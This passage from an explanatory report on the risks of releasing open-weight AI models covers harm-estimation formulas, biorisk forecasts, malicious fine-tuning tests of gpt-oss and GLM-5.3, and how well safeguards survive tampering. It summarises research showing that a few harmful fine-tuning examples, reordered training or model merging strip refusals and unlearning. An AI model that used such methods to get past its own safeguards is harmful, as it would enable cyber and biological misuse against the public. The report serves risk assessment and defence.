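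They describe the multipliers as "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting guesses, and say that nobody should use the numbers in a release decision without independent validation. Their firmest conclusion is a narrower one, that even with the lowest estimate of global cybercrime, a public interface to such a model adds $13.6 billion of harm a year, well above the $1 billion they use as a reference point. The $1 billion comes from a Californian law, SB 53, which applies it to the damage from a single incident, so they treat it only as a guide to scale.

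Other parts of the calculation are also uncertain. They count only the harm from extra attempts, not from existing attempts becoming more successful. If the success rate of the 80 million existing phishing attempts rose from 10 to 12 percent, the total would increase by $16 billion. The estimate could also be too high. They used a 60 percent success rate for attacks on a large company, but multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gives 8.4 percent. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no benefit. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from common attacks such as phishing and simple malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders used it to prevent 75 percent of the harm from these attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

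Even with these corrections, the total for downloadable weights would still be exactly double the total for a public interface, as long as the multiplier for weights is 2 for every attacker.

But one number probably doesn't fit every attacker. In the row for trusted access, the multiplier is 90 times as high for the most skilled attackers as for the least skilled, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer and an amateur rarely can. By the same reasoning, publishing the weights should make more difference to amateurs than to states, which could probably have used the closed model anyway.

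The multiplier for open weights also depends on what they are compared with. Anterola and colleagues compare downloadable weights with a public interface that lacks the safety filters in the next row of the table. The weights lead to about 3.5 times as much added harm as a filtered interface and about 420 times as much as trusted access. A reader who sees only "open weights: 2.00" could easily apply it to a developer whose interface is much better protected than the one in the calculation.

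The researchers also propose a way to build the multiplier from quantities that auditors could measure:

*s* = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Access is attackers' ability to get hold of the model, and capability retained is how much of its dangerous ability they can still use. Throughput is how much work they can get out of it, detection failure is how often their misuse goes unnoticed, and leakage covers indirect routes such as theft. The 2.00 for downloadable weights is not broken down in this way. As an example with invented values, measured relative to a public interface, access of 1.1, capability of 1.3, unchanged throughput and detection failure of 1.4 would give a multiplier of 2.0 with no leakage. If attackers had to rent expensive computers and got 30 percent less work out of the model as a result, the multiplier would fall to 1.4. Breaking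 the number down forces an assessor to consider effects that lower the multiplier as well as those that raise it.

### Counting each group of attackers

An assessor can avoid choosing an overall multiplier by calculating the harm for each group of attackers and adding up the results. This requires three numbers per group:

- *B*, the baseline harm the group causes in a year without the model
- *u*, the uplift, or proportional increase in that harm if the whole group had unrestricted use of the model
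- *a*, the group's effective access under a given release condition, from 0 to 1

In the simplest case, a share *a* of the group's activity gets the full uplift and the rest continues as before. The group's total harm is then (1 − *a*) × *B* + *a* × *B* × (1 + *u*), which simplifies to *B* + *B* × *u* × *a*. Subtracting the baseline leaves the harm the model adds, and summing over the groups gives:

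added harm = sum of (*B* × *u* × *a*)

Publishing the weights changes only *a*, provided that *u* already describes what attackers could do with unrestricted use, including any fine-tuning. The figures in the next table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Group | *B* | *u* | *a*, interface | *a*, open weights | Added harm, interface | Added harm, open weights | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
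| Opportunists | $2bn | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $0.10bn | $0.80bn | 8 |
| Organised groups | $10bn | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | $1.20bn | $2.70bn | 2.25 |
| States | $4bn | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | $0.32bn | $0.40bn | 1.25 |
| All | $16bn | | | | $1.62bn | $3.90bn | 2.4 |

With these numbers, the model adds $1.62 billion of harm a year if it is offered through an interface and $3.90 billion if its weights can be downloaded. The marginal risk of publishing the weights is therefore $2.28 billion a year compared with offering the model through an interface, or $3.90 billion compared with keeping it internal.

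The overall multiplier is 2.4, but it varies widely by type of actor. Opportunists cause eight times as much added harm with the weights as with the interface, because refusals and account bans had stopped most of them. States cause only a quarter more. Organised groups account for $1.50 billion of the $2.28 billion increase, about two-thirds, because they cause the most harm to begin with. A developer who looked only at the multipliers might concentrate on opportunists and overlook most of the harm.

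A group's multiplier is its access with the weights divided by its access through the interface, because *B* and *u* cancel. The overall multiplier is the average of the group multipliers, weighted by the harm each group adds through the interface, so it depends on which groups the model helps.

Suppose a second model helps beginners greatly but experts little, so that *u* is 1.0 for opportunists, 0.1 for organised groups and 0 for states. With the same baseline harm and access figures, it adds $0.60 billion of expected harm through an interface and $2.50 billion as a download, a multiplier of 4.2. An assessor who applied the first model's multiplier of 2.4 would predict $1.44 billion for the download and underestimate the harm by more than $1 billion. For a third model that helps mainly states, with *u* of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the multiplier is only 1.45.

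A multiplier estimated for one model therefore doesn't transfer to another, even when the safeguards are equally strong. A higher multiplier also doesn't necessarily mean a more harmful release. The second model has a much higher multiplier than the first, but publishing its weights adds $1.90 billion in expected harm compared with releasing it through an interface, less than the $2.28 billion for the first model. This is another reason to state marginal risk in absolute terms.

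The formula treats the groups as separate, but criminals sell each other tools and services. If an organised group builds an easy-to-use hacking program from a downloaded model and sells it, opportunists gain access they would otherwise lack, and their *a* should reflect this. The same trade can lead to double counting, so an assessor has to assign each loss to one group. SaferAI's researchers ran into this problem with brokers who steal and sell passwords, because most of the damage occurs later, when a buyer uses the passwords in a ransomware attack.

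The uplift figures also have to match the baseline. If attackers already have a rival's open-weight model that is nearly as good, *B* should include the harm they do with it and *u* should cover only what the new model adds. The access figures decide the comparison between release conditions, but they are usually the hardest to estimate because they depend on how well safeguards hold up and on who has the skill and hardware to run the model.

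If a harm has never occurred, *B* is zero, so the formula gives zero however dangerous the model is. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. For such harms, the assessor has to estimate the added harm under unrestricted use directly, in deaths or dollars, and multiply it by *a*.

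### Why there is no biological threshold

Biological weapons come close to this situation. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to these weapons and concluded that they could not yet set a numerical threshold. In cybersecurity, they could check each part of the equation against records of real events, such as breach reports. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts in the modern era is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but no one can check those estimates against real events.

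The researchers divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, releasing it and evading detection. Language models help most with planning, where the obstacle is information. The other stages depend more on physical materials and hands-on skill. Help with planning has a limited effect if planning was not the main obstacle. If attackers would already get through a stage 80 percent of the time, perfect help with that stage raises the chance of overall success by at most a quarter. The researchers regard this reassurance as temporary, because laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools are beginning to weaken the other barriers.

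Existing studies each cover part of the problem. The research organisation RAND compared attack plans written with and without AI, but it judged each plan as a whole and gave no probabilities for individual stages. Anthropic ran trials in which people wrote laboratory protocols with and without its models. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, while testers judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the changes may be noise. Outsiders also can't repeat the trials.

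Anterola and colleagues describe a threshold that could be used once better evidence exists. A model would cross it if a simulation, run with the experts' ranges of uncertainty, showed that the model might multiply the chance of a successful attack by a factor fixed in advance, such as two. The increase would have to come from the difficult stages of acquisition, preparation and release. Until experts have supplied estimates for those stages, there is no estimate of biological risk to which an exposure multiplier can be applied.

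### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Experts can still estimate the overall risk directly. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

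Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had done so by April 2025.

The study's participants also estimated the effect of safeguards, including a requirement to keep leading models proprietary. They had to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent without the safeguards and 0.4 percent with them, a reduction that removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. For an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people, the smallest the study considered, these figures correspond to 1,250 and 400 expected deaths a year.

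The Forecasting Research Institute asked about two measures together, and the 0.4 percent applies when both are in force, so closed weights should not be credited with the whole reduction. One measure required leading models to be proprietary and protected against jailbreaking. The other required companies that make synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen their customers and orders. Screening would also work against someone using a downloaded model, who would still have to obtain the materials. Publishing weights would make little difference to the forecast if screening accounted for most of the reduction, but the difference could be close to the full 0.85 percentage points if screening accounted for almost none.

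To estimate the marginal risk of open weights, experts would need to consider open and closed weights, each with and without screening. They should also estimate the differences between these cases directly, because subtracting one group median from another doesn't necessarily give the median of the experts' estimates of the difference.

A later experiment gives reason for caution about the higher forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes an eight-week trial in which the nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Only 5.2 percent of the group with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the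 internet group, a difference small enough to be chance.

The median forecast from 77 forecasters was 27 percent for the group with AI. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 percent. Experts had thus underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. Both errors matter for any method that relies on experts to turn test scores into probabilities of harm, including SaferAI's.

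After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their definition included laboratory accidents, which restricting attackers' access to a model would not prevent. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded, their median forecast rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. On these figures, a fivefold improvement in laboratory success slightly more than doubles the risk of an outbreak, so *u* is about 1.3, whereas a direct conversion would give 4.

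The trial supplied some models without their safeguards, so it came closer to measuring the uplift from unrestricted use than the uplift from the access ordinary customers have. But its result applies to models from mid-2025, so an assessor who wants a value of *u* for a model released in late 2026 would need a new trial with that model.

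## Testing what a modified copy of the model can do

In the formula for added harm, *u* is the uplift from unrestricted use of a model. For an open-weight release, an assessor should estimate *u* for the strongest version that attackers could make from the weights, which may be far more dangerous than the model as released. For example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about the stages of a biological attack because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

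### Why ordinary tests give a lower bound

Further training can make a model more dangerous by stopping it from refusing, which exposes knowledge it already had, or by teaching it new skills. Ordinary tests of the shipped model miss both effects. Tse and colleagues therefore treat the results of such tests as a lower bound, and consider adversarial fine-tuning tests necessary before a developer publishes weights.

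Testing only the shipped model can lead to a large underestimate of the harm from publishing the weights. In the invented example of three groups of attackers, organised groups cause $10 billion of harm a year without the model. With an uplift of 0.3 and effective access of 0.9, publishing the weights adds $2.7 billion a year. If the assessor had tested only the shipped model, and its refusals had made the uplift look like 0.05, the estimate would have been $0.45 billion, a sixth as much.

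But not every group can make the strongest version. The assessor can allow for this by keeping *u* at the strongest version's level and lowering *a*, the group's effective access. Suppose all the organised groups with access can get a copy without refusals, which gives an uplift of 0.2, but only a third of them can get one with extra training, which gives 0.3. Their effective access is then 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the added harm is $2.1 billion. If somebody posts the more capable copy online, the added harm returns to $2.7 billion.

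Developers of closed models also have outsiders test versions without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants that OpenAI gave testers before releasing the model in November 2026, including one with no biological safeguards. Testing such a variant shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but not what an attacker could add by training it further. Further training matters less for a closed model, because outsiders can train it only if the developer sells that service or somebody steals the weights.

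### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger refusals conceal. The researchers, who work at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Measuring this directly would take a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be hazardous to publish. They therefore multiply two simpler scores:

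effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Compliance is the share of a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

The researchers tested five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous biology requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95 percent. At those rates, removing safeguards raises the largest model's effective capability by 0.77, from 0.04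 to 0.81, and the smallest model's by about 0.5.

The gap is wider for larger models because they contain more knowledge. But most of the released models scored low at every size, because the larger ones also refused more reliably. A developer who tested only the released versions could conclude that a model with 405 billion parameters was no more dangerous than one with 1 billion. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern, although two model families are too few to establish a general rule.

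Multiplying the two scores probably understates the effect of size, because a model that guesses at random among four answers gets 25 percent right. After correcting for guessing, the largest Llama model scored about 80 percent, twice the smallest model's score of about 40 percent. The method may also overstate the danger, since a model that answers harmless questions well may still answer dangerous ones badly. One of the two ways of removing safeguards also lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops for larger models. The other way barely lowered it.

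A small safety gap may mean that the model knows little that is dangerous, but it may also mean that the model refused very little in the first place, so it isn't necessarily reassuring. The gap is useful mainly for judging how misleading the developer's ordinary tests are. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

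### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on 5 August 2025, the day the company released gpt-oss. The paper describes the first detailed malicious fine-tuning test, in which testers train a model to be as dangerous as possible before evaluating it. Unlike Dombrowski and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers tried to make their model more knowledgeable or skilled.

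The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took that attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely.

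OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks, including web research and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to break into a system to find hidden text.

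For biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
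| Unwritten practical knowledge | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on stages of an attack | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four tests run with SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

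Even with the extra training, the model remained worse than human experts at debugging laboratory procedures. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available from open-weight models, but would not significantly advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks, which require a series of steps, without hints. Training the model not to refuse didn't help, because gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Most of its failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time, using tools and persisting with a promising approach.

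The researchers estimated that with more attempts, 367 per puzzle, the model would solve 75 percent of the professional puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably could not.

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, the model it was testing, and a weak attempt to bring out dangerous abilities would have favoured release. But the researchers did not give the same malicious training to the open-weight rivals they compared it with, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

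### What a better-funded attacker might add

A state could spend far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, it could collect more varied training data, since OpenAI's included no previously unknown flaws in real software. It could also build a more elaborate agent that tracks progress and delegates parts of an attack to other agents, or combine gpt-oss with other models.

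An attacker could also try to restore knowledge that the developer kept out of the model. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half before training gpt-oss. Yet gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general capability whose biology data was not reduced. The researchers suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training the model on the missing data.

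That may not hold for other models. Casper and colleagues cite projects in which filtering the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, so OpenAI's filter may have removed too little. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested filtering on open-weight protein models, which are smaller and more specialised than language models. Its paper *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. If a developer relies on filtered data to justify a release, its testers should try to restore what the filter removed.

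### How the comparison has aged

The open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison are no longer among the best. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released in December 2025. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was the most capable at cyber tasks of the open-weight models it had tested by then. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3.

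Attackers now have better models, so the risk that gpt-oss adds is probably smaller than it was in 2025. But a developer planning a release today can't rely on OpenAI's result, because a model that clearly surpasses GLM-5.3 would add capabilities that no open-weight model had in 2025, and o3 is no longer a useful upper reference point. OpenAI's researchers expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

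### How much further training added to GLM-5.3

Further training can improve a model's cybersecurity abilities much more than it did for gpt-oss, as GLM-5.3 shows. According to Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier, and all of its improvements come from later training. A base model is the result of the first and longest phase of training, on large amounts of text. The table shows Z.ai's own figures.

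| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser engine) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved with a two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.3 was only modestly better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, where GLM-5.2 was already strong, but it was much better at turning flaws into working attacks. With two hours per task, it solved 3.6 times as many ExploitGym tasks.

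Z.ai describes this as an emergent ability that developed faster than the company expected as it increased training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts could be partly true, so an assessor needs to know how much general training and targeted practice each contributed. If general training in programming is enough to improve hacking skills, a company could make a more dangerous copy without intending to.

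Other testers have confirmed that the model is strong. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research company Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

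On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders. Anthropic has an interest in the findings because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and the report supports its decision to restrict access. The researchers acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

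*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises Anthropic's figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. Z.ai's score of 54.4 on the same benchmark is much higher than GLM-5.3's 12 percent here because it gives credit for partial progress. On a second test, which had 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time, Mythos Preview 6 percent and GLM-5.2 not at all. Anthropic interprets the rise from zero as the crossing of a threshold, but the numbers are small. With one attempt per task, a model that succeeds 3 percent of the time would still score zero in about one test out of twenty.

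In another trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The task was closer to a real attack than a benchmark is, but this was a single trial directed by an expert.

GLM-5.3's scores show that the base model could support much stronger hacking skills than GLM-5.2 had. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 five weeks later. Treating GLM-5.2's scores as the limit of what its weights could be used for would have been a serious mistake. However, GLM-5.3 does not show what a criminal group could make from GLM-5.2, because Z.ai built the base model itself, has experienced staff, and doesn't state on the download page what the extra training cost.

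*CyberFactory* (2026) describes a research project that obtained a similar gain from another company's base model, using specialised training to raise the CyberGym score of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.5 from 29.6 to 58.1 percent. OpenAI's gain in 2025 may therefore have been small more because of gpt-oss's weaknesses and the limited training data than because of any general limit on what fine-tuning can add.

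### A checklist for judging a test

A developer that reports a malicious fine-tuning test should give enough detail for outsiders to judge how close the test came to the worst case.

1. *Budget.* Find out how much computing the testers used and whether the scores were still rising when they stopped. Results at several budgets are more useful than a single result, because criminals and states can afford very different amounts. The time allowed for each task matters as well: GLM-5.3 solved 24 percent more ExploitGym tasks in six hours than in two.

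2. *Skill.* Check which attackers could do what the testers did. OpenAI's researchers used in-house methods, and they note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Their result is therefore a better guide to what a capable organisation could do than to what an amateur could do alone.

3. *Tools.* See whether the model could search the web, run programs and work with other models, as a real attacker's could. OpenAI allowed a browser and a command line but used fairly simple agent software. The browser helped considerably in biology, but in cybersecurity it turned up useful information only 4 percent of the time.

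4. *Comparison models.* Make sure that they include the strongest models available at the time of release, and that the testers gave them the same training, tools and time. Otherwise the difference in scores may come from the set-up. *CyberFactory* gives GLM-5.2 a CyberGym score of 43.3 percent with a one-hour limit, whereas Z.ai reports 77.2 and sets no time limit in its CyberGym tests. That difference of 34 points is larger than the 28.5 points Qwen 3.5 gained from specialised training.

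5. *What the testers left untried.* Ask for a list of methods they skipped as well as those that failed, and of dangers they did not test. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, for instance, because it judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous in that area. Training methods also improve after a release, so attackers may later get more out of the same weights. The developer should repeat the test when better methods appear, because governments and defenders need to know what attackers can now do with it.

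## Estimating how well built-in safeguards survive fine-tuning

Once a model's weights are public, each group's effective access *a* depends largely on the safeguards inside the model. A safeguard would greatly lower the estimate of harm if removing it took experts months, but would barely change it if an amateur could do so in an afternoon. Since 2023, researchers have cheaply removed most of the safeguards they have tested, though models that never learned the dangerous material have been more resistant to tampering.

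### How little training undoes refusals

The best-known demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, released by Qi, Zeng and colleagues in October 2023. They tested two chat models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests: Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers for a fee. The researchers trained each model on 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. In separate runs, they trained the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. The table shows the share of responses with the worst grade before and after training.

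| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 33.8% | 0.6% → 18.8% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo is the one that Gomes cites, which cost less than 20 cents.

The harmless datasets had a smaller effect, but a worrying one, because users can cause it by accident. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' questions may weaken its refusals without noticing, so an assessment of accidents should not assume that adapted copies are as safe as the original. Narrow training can also have strange side effects. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure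 code and that then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

Later work on other models has mostly confirmed the 2023 result. Casper and colleagues find that hostile training has consistently undone even the best safety fine-tuning within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, collecting harmful examples is not much of an obstacle either. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

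### What each kind of defence changes

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase of training. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It changes which requests the model answers but leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to reverse a small adjustment. Consistent with this, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama 3 models' accuracy on hazardous subjects hardly changed when they lost their refusals.

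Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the hazardous knowledge itself hard to recover. Unlearning methods often disrupt the signals inside the model when a hazardous subject comes up, so that it gives wrong or meaningless answers. In other methods, the developer repeatedly simulates malicious fine-tuning, measures how much dangerous ability it restores, and adjusts the weights so that the next run restores less. Ideally, an attacker would then need something close to full retraining to restore that ability. But developers can simulate only a narrow range of attacks, and real attackers can use others.

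Developers can also intervene earlier, by filtering the pretraining data. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing material, which takes suitable texts as well as computing time. But developers have to choose the filter before an expensive training run, and they may find out only at the end that it let too much through.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

Researchers who publish a new defence usually test it themselves. Casper and colleagues write that these researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best defences have withstood only several hundred training steps when others attacked them. One step usually covers several examples, so these figures are closer than they look, and the individual re-tests show more clearly how well defences hold up.

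Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked RMU, a leading unlearning method, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Fine-tuning an RMU-treated model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects restored most of its dangerous ability. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024) found more evidence of this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retaught them some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the remaining facts.

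A defence can also look strong because of how its developers set up the test. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two defences built specifically to survive fine-tuning. Small changes to the original tests, such as putting the training examples in a different random order, could break the defences.

This matters because an attacker can try many variations and needs only one to work. Suppose a defence holds against 90 percent of the possible training settings. An attacker who tries 20 settings at random has an 88 percent chance of finding one that breaks it (1 − 0.9²⁰). An average across settings is therefore misleading, and an assessor should ask for the worst result. Tests should also cover a wide range of attacks. Most published tests cover only fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues point out that pruning, quantization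 and merging a model with another can also weaken safeguards.

Developers may also have commercial reasons not to use the strongest defences. The few defences that survive repeated hostile training tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, which customers would notice.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes a similar result for open-weight genomic models, which work with genetic sequences instead of text. One way of locking the weights made standard fine-tuning less effective at recovering restricted abilities related to viruses, but attackers who knew about the lock still recovered some of them. The review recommends using such locks only alongside other safeguards.

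Encrypting the weights, or tying them to approved hardware, would give stronger protection. But users could no longer run and change the model freely, so it would not be open-weight in the usual sense. According to Casper and colleagues, methods for computing on encrypted data are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

### Models that never learned the material

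The strongest evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats, using a keyword list to flag documents and a trained classifier to check them. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train a model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

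The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats than the unfiltered ones and did just as well on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much training as the defences added after pretraining could withstand.

An attack of ten thousand steps costs little. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations here. One modern data-centre processor doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about nine hours, for about $26 at $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and they doubt whether anyone yet knows how to build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier.

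Collecting the training text may be a bigger obstacle than getting the computing power. Three hundred million tokens is roughly 225 million words, or more than 2,000 books, and the text has to be about the right subject. It is unclear how much this would delay a real attacker, so an assessor who wants to give a developer credit for filtering should ask for tests with much larger budgets and for an estimate of how hard the data would be to collect.

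Filtering can also be bypassed without any training. When the researchers gave a filtered model a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper, it could still answer questions about biological threats. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to a search tool that finds such texts. Adding an unlearning method helped stop the released model from using them, but fine-tuning could undo this protection.

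A person using a filtered model therefore has to find the right documents, or have the model find them. This should hinder a novice more than a specialist who already knows what to look for. The model's own ignorance may also make it worse at searching, since human experts are better than other people at searching for technical answers. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If it is true of them, filtering would reduce *a* substantially for amateurs even when they have a search engine.

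Results from biology may not apply to other dangers. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole area of science. It has worked less well against simple behaviours, such as producing toxic language, and against niche scientific topics. In the malicious fine-tuning test, OpenAI's partial filter had little apparent effect on gpt-oss. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small by current standards, and a larger model might learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses.

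Several recent reviews nevertheless favour filtering. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes careful data curation and filtering as the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. These opinions are less independent than they seem, because Stephen Casper, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus and gave feedback on the framework by Tse and colleagues. The opinions may well be right, but they are based on a small number of experiments.

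A newer approach would avoid the need to discard the hazardous material. Tse and colleagues describe research from 2026 that confines selected capabilities to separate modules during pretraining, so the developer can leave those modules out of the public release. So far this has worked only at small scale.

### What Moonshot's filter removed

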